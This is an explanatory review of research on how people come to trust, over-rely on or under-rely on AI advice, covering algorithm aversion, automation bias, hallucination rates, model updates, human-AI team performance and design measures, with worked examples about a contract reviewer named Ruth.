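*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people react unreasonably to errors. The study had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model at work, errors included, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also watched it beat the human. Someone who weighed both records fairly would have become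 more likely to choose the model. Participants may have reacted this way because they expected the model, but not the human, to be nearly perfect.

Later tests narrowed the claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to an estimate when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. (Cabitza and colleagues use "algorithm appreciation" in a different sense.) Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found no aversion to an algorithm until participants had seen it make mistakes. After that, participants relied on it less than on a human adviser, though signs that it was learning reduced the difference. The aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found therefore seems to be a reaction to visible errors, and people who have seen none may well prefer the algorithm. All this work used numerical forecasts and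 estimates, so it's less clear how someone reacts to the latest mistake of a chatbot she has used every day for a year.

People also lose trust in human experts who make visible mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients while they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, in some versions with an AI checking the work. They combined the results with those of 157 people in a similar experiment on academic advising. Errors lowered participants' trust in the expert, even when the AI caught the error and the scan turned out well. Their trust in the AI changed comparatively little, so the AI gained little trust by catching errors. The AI never made a mistake in these experiments, so they can't show whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake.

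### Apology, explanation and repair

Researchers call a failure that lowers trust a *trust violation*, and they have tested several ways a system can respond to one, with much of this work using robots. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette and colleagues (2015) put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore people's willingness to follow it when offered as the robot next asked them to follow, but not when offered immediately after the mistake.

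Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment (*Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, 2023), a robot co-worker failed several times and responded each time with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective.

Repairing trust isn't always good for the user. An apology doesn't change a system's record of right and wrong answers. If the system is as unreliable as before, users who trust it again because of an apology will also over-rely on it again. Explanations carry a similar risk. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) found that people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

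A useful explanation helps someone predict the next failure. Suppose Ruth learns that all 4 wrong answers came from badly scanned contracts and all 6 right ones from clean copies. If her original expectation was about clean copies, her tally for those is now 14 to 2, or 88%, and she knows to read the bad scans herself. Her trust has become more specific to the assistant's function, as Lee and See recommend, and she has not discarded any evidence. An explanation such as "I misread the clause" would not help her predict which answers will be wrong.

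### Learning without the answers

Everything so far assumes that Ruth finds out which answers were right. If the firm's lawyer never reviews her contracts, she has no tally to update. She can still count how often the assistant agrees with her, but that is a poor substitute. On the 100 clauses that the lawyer did mark, Ruth's first answers matched the assistant's 70 times. Judging by agreement, she would have put its accuracy at 70% when it was actually 80%, because she would have counted it as wrong on the 20 clauses where it was right and she was wrong, and as right on the 10 where both were wrong. More clauses like these would make her more confident in the 70% figure without correcting it.

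Later events sometimes show whether an AI's work on a contract was sound, but slowly and unevenly. The firm may discover a missing liability cap only when a supplier's mistake costs it money, and it may never discover a bad clause that nobody disputes.

Ventura and colleagues never told the participants in the skin experiment which predictions were correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their trust in the predictions at 70 on average and estimated their accuracy at 72. The average trust rating was close to the AI's real accuracy on the cases they saw, though the researchers suspect this may have been chance. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. However, 15 cases is a short trial, and the experiment can't show that the lack of feedback was the cause because it had no comparison group that received the answers.

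Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand. Each participant worked through one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated. The introduction they received beforehand added about 3%. But some of that 31% probably results from how calibration is measured. If everyone gave a trust rating of about 70 whatever they saw, only those whose set happened to contain about 70% correct predictions would look well calibrated. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a fairer guide to how much people noticed.

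Users who get no feedback may be able to check answers themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students and staff at a German technical university, conducted in three waves over about six months. Participants increasingly used AI for difficult problems, while the share who thought they could check the answers rose slightly and then fell.

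| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Believe they can solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Believe they can check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

These percentages represent very few people. The last row is roughly 18 out of 21, 32 out of 35 and 15 out of 22, so a few different answers would have removed most of the fall. The study also used a convenience sample whose membership changed. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third, and they may be less sure of themselves than staff. Hümmer and colleagues had no control group, did not test the differences statistically, and asked people about their ability to check answers but did not test it.

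Even if the fall in confidence is real, it has two possible explanations. People who hand difficult problems to AI may lose the skill of checking the answers, or they may have discovered, after months of trying, that checking was always harder than they thought, in which case their confidence has become more accurate. Hümmer and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them.

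One result suggests overconfidence. On the hardest test problem, which was to maximise a profit under several constraints, only 47.8% of the answers submitted in the third wave were correct, but 93.8% of the ratings showed confidence in the AI's solution. Only participants who had used ChatGPT on the problem gave that rating, so the two figures don't cover quite the same group, and elsewhere the paper puts the gap at 34.6 points instead of 46. Over the same six months, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8, while the average rating of data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

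### A target that moves

The Beta–Binomial model also assumes that the assistant's accuracy stays the same while Ruth learns about it. This is often false for current AI models, and the accuracy figure leaves out much of what she needs to know.

It leaves out what models do when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects including law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra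 at 59%.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses 4% of the time, giving about 1 wrong answer, and the second guesses 59% of the time, giving about 18. When the first model answers, it is wrong less than 2% of the time, so someone who has used it for months can reasonably trust a plain answer. With the second model, the same habit would mislead her about one time in five.

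A model can have a high guess rate and still be accurate overall. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its guess rate was therefore more than half. Artificial Analysis (2025) earlier attributed such guessing to the way most tests are scored. They reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

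A few trials also won't reveal how consistent an assistant is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%. Independent errors could explain a drop of this size, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get five out of five right only 86% of the time. But someone who tests an assistant by asking each question once will see only the higher figure. If Ruth gets a good answer about a penalty clause on Monday, she has learned less than she thinks about how well the assistant will handle a slightly different clause on Thursday.

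The vendor can then replace the model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a guess rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The 59% it found for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later isn't directly comparable with the 51%, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy. Changing a setting can also affect the guess rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, where it used more computation to reason before answering.

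Suppose Ruth has checked 100 of the old model's answers and found 80 right, and the vendor switches to a model that is right 60% of the time on her contracts. She checks 20 more answers and finds 12 right. If she keeps one continuous tally, she now expects 92/120, or 77%, to be right. If she counts her old record as only 10 answers, 8 of them right, she expects 20/30, or 67%, which is much closer to the true rate. The long experience that made her trust accurate before the switch now makes her slower to adjust. If the new model were better than the old one, she would go on checking more than she needed to. She can discount the old tally only if she knows about the switch, and the product's name and appearance may not have changed.

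A new model may also fail in different places, so that the warning signs Ruth has learned no longer apply. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in overall ability. Yet ten days later, in the commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and reported that most users' feedback was negative. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. Omissions are especially hard for users to learn from. Ruth may eventually find out that an answer was wrong, but she would have to know what was missing from a contract review to notice the omission.

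Laboratory studies of learned trust usually keep the system the same, or change only how often it is right. When a familiar assistant gets a new model, the effect on a person's reliance therefore mostly has to be inferred from tests of the models and from arithmetic like Ruth's. A direct test would follow the same people through a real update, telling only some of them about it, and record how long each group kept treating the new model like the old one.

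## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Even if Ruth knew the assistant's exact accuracy, she would still have to decide whether to believe what it told her about a particular clause, because an average doesn't show whether any one answer is right. People make the mistake of accepting bad advice and also of rejecting good advice, and some of the causes can lead the same person to do both on the same day.

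### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to an automated system's output and too little to the evidence against it. If the assistant flags a harmless clause and Ruth deletes it, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. If it overlooks a missing liability cap and she doesn't look for one, she makes an error of omission, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning.

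*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

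This is over-reliance, which experience reduced but did not eliminate. But the gaps overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap is the benefit of the right suggestions. The product also went, without warning, from always being right to being wrong 30% of the time.

Experts gave way to AI advice less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they judged tissue images with and without it. In 38 of the 560 assessments with advice (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, and in 29, correct advice led them to drop a wrong one. The 7% includes assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert in the denominator, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seems to have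 made them larger.

People sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young adults from nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The experiment used the judge–advisor set-up, with advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Both the cadets and the young adults rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The paper also cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the system's output and shot the plane down.

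The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training had made their trust better calibrated. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

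### What checking costs

Some unchecked errors come from a decision that checking isn't worth the trouble. Checking pays when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of looking

Suppose it takes Ruth ten minutes to check one of the assistant's answers, and her time costs the firm £10. A mistake in an ordinary clause costs the firm £400 on average, so checking pays if the assistant is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is £20, and Ruth should check it. At 1%, the expected loss is £4, and she should move on to the next clause. For a liability clause where a mistake could cost £100,000, she should check even if the assistant is wrong only once in 5,000 answers.

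This assumes that looking always reveals the error. If Ruth notices only half of the assistant's mistakes, looking helps her half as much, and at a 5% error rate she only breaks even.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises other experiments in which people engaged more with a task when checking was easier or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

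The wish to save effort leads people to over-rely on an AI when accepting its answer is easiest, as when a chatbot has already written the paragraph. It can lead them to under-rely on the AI when keeping their own answer is easier. Someone who can't spare the effort to check and is afraid of a mistake may also ignore the advice altogether.

Making advice easy to check doesn't guarantee that people will check it well. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages that participants visited. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and the choice depended more on their existing views of chatbots than on the answer they were given. Participants still accepted some wrong answers and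 rejected some right ones.

The formula explains part of this. The accuracy bonus was only 10p a question, about what a participant earned in 29 seconds at the study's rate of pay. Ordinary web searches also did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI source did. Yazan and colleagues had chosen each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the mistake.

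### Base rates and rare errors

Base-rate neglect means judging a case by how well the evidence fits it while ignoring how common such cases are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. The test will be positive for 8 of the 10 women with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7%, have cancer. Many people, including doctors, put the figure at 80%. Someone who makes this mistake about an AI's warnings will believe too many of them.

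In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the AI's assumed base rates are skewed too. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from lists of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease they described as very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI models. One model had learned from equal numbers of the three diseases, and the other from data in which about nine in ten cases were dengue. Both models were right on exactly half of the patients shown.

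Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 55% of the time with the balanced model, but only 12% of the time with the skewed one. They were also better at resisting the skewed model's wrong advice, keeping 75% of their correct answers compared with 58% with the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias and began ignoring the model's advice, even when it was right. Yet the advice still pushed their answers towards dengue, and over the course of the trials they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice. The bias therefore seems to have caused both under-reliance and a gradual drift towards the model's errors.

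The under-reliance may have been partly reasonable. Participants were told that dengue was very rare, but the invented patients had it far more often than real Europeans do. A participant who relied on the base rate she was given, and so refused to diagnose dengue, would often have lost marks for rejecting correct advice.

The screening arithmetic also shows why the rare errors of a good system are so hard to catch. Suppose the assistant gives Ruth 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and she becomes suspicious of 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. She will doubt 107 answers, and the assistant will be right in 99 of those cases. If she overrules it whenever she has doubts, she will fix 8 errors and introduce up to 99. If she learns that her doubts are nearly always mistaken and stops acting on them, all 10 errors will remain. With an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time,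 the same suspicions would be correct in two cases out of three, so she would have good reason to act on them.

Experiments on automation are consistent with this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Rare errors also survive because the person would have made them anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the model turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times.

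### Confidence in oneself

Whether Ruth follows advice also depends on how good she thinks she is at the task. If she overrates herself, she will reject advice that would have helped. Von Felten and colleagues cite research that found such under-reliance. If she underrates herself, she will give up her own correct answers too easily.

Reliance is harder to study with language models because people can use part of an answer and ignore the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an answer may also contain arguments for both of two options, or a person may accept the reasoning but not the conclusion. In either case, it is unclear whether the person relied on the model.

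*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured how much advice people took by how similar their text was to the AI's. In the first study, 200 US adults planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. They asked for it 81% of the time. People who were confident in their own planning asked less often and copied less, while people who were confident in the AI asked more often and copied more. Of the plans written with advice, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's text.

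Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Of the plans written with advice, 15% included that step, compared with 30% of those written without it. In a second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and removed more steps. People with advice included 18% of the removed steps, and people without it included 25%.

| | With AI advice | Without AI advice |
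|---|---|---|
| Study 1: plans including the removed step | 15% | 30% |
| Study 1: completeness of plans | 55% | 27% |
| Study 2: removed steps included | 18% | 25% |
| Study 2: completeness of plans | 56% | 44% |

The advice made plans more complete but made people less likely to notice what it left out. The completeness scores need some caution because GPT-4 marked the plans by counting steps from a model answer, which favours anyone who copies a long list. But the missing steps are a good test of omission errors, and the second study assigned people at random, so the difference can't be due to careless people choosing to take advice.

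In the second study, receiving advice also raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, even though their plans were more likely to lack the removed steps. People who felt surer of themselves beforehand wrote more complete plans and included more of the removed steps, but confidence in the AI predicted neither.

### Fluent, warm and personal answers

A language model can express a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that citations, a neat structure and an assertive tone can all suggest expertise, and that human raters, whose preferences shape how developers train models, often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that an explanation can also make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. All this makes over-reliance likely, but direct evidence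 is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study testing whether fluent language itself increases automation bias among clinicians.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave half of the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one. Warmth didn't make them noticeably less likely to check the answers, so its effect on over-reliance was indirect.

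The same researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), then tested warmth on a question with no right answer in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and in some conversations it explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

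The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal context reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test either explanation.

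The style made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant's competence lower but were more likely to follow its advice.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment doesn't show this. The assistant always spoke last, encouraged people to reconsider, and made arguments that the experts had no chance to answer. No group heard the same arguments from a person. Changing one's mind after hearing the other side can be reasonable, and without a correct budget to compare against, we can't tell whether participants relied on the assistant too much.

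Warmth made people more likely to agree with false factual claims in one experiment and made an argument less persuasive in another. The factual questions were hard and had definite answers, so a friendly tone may have swayed people who were unsure. Designers can't assume that a colder assistant will always reduce over-reliance.

### People and AI against the better of the two

These causes would matter less if their effects cancelled out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see how people and AI performed together. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

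People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Ruth's results fit the same pattern, since she got 78 clauses right with the assistant, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the assistant alone.

The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could have been due to chance. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

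Three of the experiments came from one study, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. In two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could identify birds could tell when the AI had misidentified one, but people who were nearly guessing about hotel reviews had little basis for overruling the AI.

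Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI helped people more where it was the stronger partner, so better models raise people's performance, but people using them still lose some of what the model could have achieved alone.

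Trials with doctors show the same thing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who used a language model scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model made little use of the good advice available to them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. But physicians and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

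*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the pattern. It analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough to beat the model itself. Even talking to Llama raised it by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

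Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI gave advice but couldn't discuss it. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the contrast to conversation. That is plausible, since asking follow-up questions can expose a mistake, but the two sets of data also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give the same people the same model with and without conversation.

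The gains also may not carry over fully to a stronger model. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people many errors to correct. If a new model got 98 of Ruth's 100 clauses right, she could correct at most 2. Even if she corrected both, wrongly overruling the model on just 3 others would leave her with a lower score than the model alone.

### When it makes sense not to check

Omar could defend adopting everything the assistant says if it is better than he is and he can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. His attempts to correct it would then mostly make things worse. Researchers will count each wrong answer he accepts as over-reliance, but he will make fewer mistakes than if he had tried to avoid them.

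The lung pathology results partly support him. With the model's help, pathologists reached the correct diagnosis 4,804 times out of 5,264, including 477 cases they had got wrong without it. The other 460 diagnoses were apparently wrong, though the model was wrong only 120 times. On those figures, following the model every time would have prevented about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Pathologists made far more errors here through under-reliance than by abandoning a correct diagnosis because of the model, which happened 12 times.

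However, the defence works only if the assistant is better than Omar on the kind of case in front of him, not just on average, and if its record comes from the current model. The assistant must also serve his firm's interests, which a product designed to favour certain suppliers would not.

Omar must also have no useful information that the assistant lacks. If he knows that the supplier missed its last three delivery dates, he has a reason to overrule advice based only on the text of the contract. The cost of a mistake must be low enough as well. A 1% error rate is acceptable for clauses that cost £400 to put right, but not for one that could bankrupt the firm. If the firm uses the assistant's wording as a template, a single error could end up in hundreds of contracts, so checking for it is worth far more than a calculation for one contract would suggest.

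Ibrahim and colleagues add that as models improve, their output becomes more convincing, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect. They also say that people will still need to oversee models for legal and social reasons. These are good reasons for somebody to check, but not for every user to check every answer. A user who can't recognise the errors adds delay and false corrections but little safety. Someone still has to keep measuring the error rate, because Omar's defence depends on knowing it and he learns nothing about it by accepting every answer.

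Finally, the person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one who bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose Omar's manager judges him by how many contracts he finishes, and nobody traces errors back to him. He then benefits from skipping a ten-minute check, even if the check would cost the firm only £10 and skipping it creates an expected loss of £20. He is responding sensibly to his incentives, and telling him to trust the assistant less would not change them.

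## Measures that bring reliance into line

A warning to trust the assistant less would not give Omar a reason to check its answers or help him tell which ones are wrong. Designers have tried other measures, which change what people see alongside the advice or what they must do before acting on it. Raees and Papangelis count 7 studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which it had a negative effect and 6 in which it had no clear effect.

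The tally counts large and small effects equally, and a study can appear in more than one category. Most of the negative examples that Raees and Papangelis list are features of the task or the person, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, so they aren't five designed measures that backfired. The positive examples include second opinions and procedures that make people think before they accept advice. The examples with no effect include displays of the AI's uncertainty and two common styles of explanation.

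### Telling a gain from a shift

A measure may reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. On the clauses where Ruth and the assistant disagreed, she switched to its answer 60% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose her screen now shows a banner warning that AI makes mistakes. The banner doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so she switches less often whether the assistant is right or wrong. Her over-reliance falls by 20 percentage points, and her under-reliance rises by the same amount.

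| Invented example | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Gap | Clauses right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at first | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 78 |
| With a general warning | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 76 |
| With a reassuring message | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 80 |
| With a signal that marks likely errors | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 82 |

Only the signal improves Ruth's judgement. The reassuring message helps her get more clauses right because the assistant is usually right when they disagree. If the assistant were less accurate than she is, the message would lead her to get fewer right. Some studies report only over-reliance, and by that measure the warning would look like a success, even though it left her with fewer right answers.

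A simple test of a measure is to subtract the rate at which people follow wrong advice from the rate at which they follow right advice, with and without the measure. If the gap stays the same, people have only become more or less willing to follow the AI. If it widens, they have got better at choosing when to follow it. The test is rough, because the gap has to shrink as people get close to following all advice or none.

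### Explanations and advice in parts

An explanation is supposed to let people inspect the AI's reasoning and reject its advice when the reasoning is bad. This can work when the explanation points to something they can check. If the assistant tells Ruth that clauses 8 to 12 contain no liability cap, she can read those five clauses to check. If it tells her that the contract departs from standard practice, she knows its reason for objecting but still can't tell whether it is right.

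*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. The paper's own experiment tested explanations together with splitting the advice into its parts. An AI that combines photographs with written data normally shows only its overall conclusion. If people could also see its conclusion from each source, they might follow the overall conclusion when the separate ones agreed and check more carefully when they conflicted.

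The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 real listings with photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall advice, which was based on both. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations, or all of these. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right for 75% of them.

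| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments added | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Decisions were about 5 percentage points more accurate with the fullest display than with the plainest, almost entirely because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 points with the overall advice alone to 12.8 with everything added. Always agreeing with the AI would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. In about two-thirds of the cases where they overruled the AI, it was right.

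When the separate assessments of a car agreed, showing them to participants raised the rate of following right advice from 71% to 80% but cut the rate of catching wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made little difference. Yet agreement was no sign that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases. Both assessments also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake.

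The participants had some reason to trust agreement between sources, since it is often a good sign in ordinary life, and nobody told them which of their decisions were right. If conflict between a system's parts did predict errors, people might learn to use it as a warning. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict instead of giving the argument for each assessment.

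Second opinions have the same problem. Raees and Papangelis list them among the helpful measures, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes work by Lu and colleagues in which people relied less on the AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. The paper also cites a more promising result, in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. An inconsistency is evidence about the particular answer, while a general account of the AI's reasoning may not be.

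### Saying how sure the AI is

A stated accuracy figure gives people a better starting point than a guess, but a single figure doesn't show how accuracy varies between kinds of case. If the vendor had told Ruth that the assistant was 75% accurate overall, she would still have checked too few penalty clauses. Ventura and colleagues add that, in earlier experiments, the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the stated accuracy or confidence.

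A confidence score on each answer can help people distinguish the assistant's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Suppose the assistant gives a score of 95% to its answer about a missing clause and 55% to its answer about a penalty clause, and these scores are accurate. Ruth still needs to know how accurate she is herself. If she judges penalty clauses correctly 70% of the time, she should usually keep her own answer, while a trainee who is right half the time should follow the assistant. The evidence on whether such scores help is mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites experiments in which showing people how likely a particular answer was to be right helped them tell good advice from bad, but Raees and Papangelis list displays of uncertainty among the measures that had no effect.

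An AI can express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. In a study of information seeking by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), first-person expressions of doubt from the AI could reduce over-reliance. Whether this helps depends on which answers the AI hedges. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors in 100 answers. If it writes "I may be wrong" on 30 answers, including 15 of the errors, half of the hedged answers are wrong but only about 7% of the rest, so the user knows which to check first. If it hedges all 100, the error rate among hedged answers is the overall 20%, and the hedges don't help the user choose which to check.

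Developers can also disclose a known weakness before people start using an AI. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-cancer experiment, where participants received one of five introductions. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the mark on the skin was the same. A check beforehand suggested that people understood the message. But it had only a small, inconsistent effect on case-by-case ratings, and no clear effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for people's existing readiness to trust AI.

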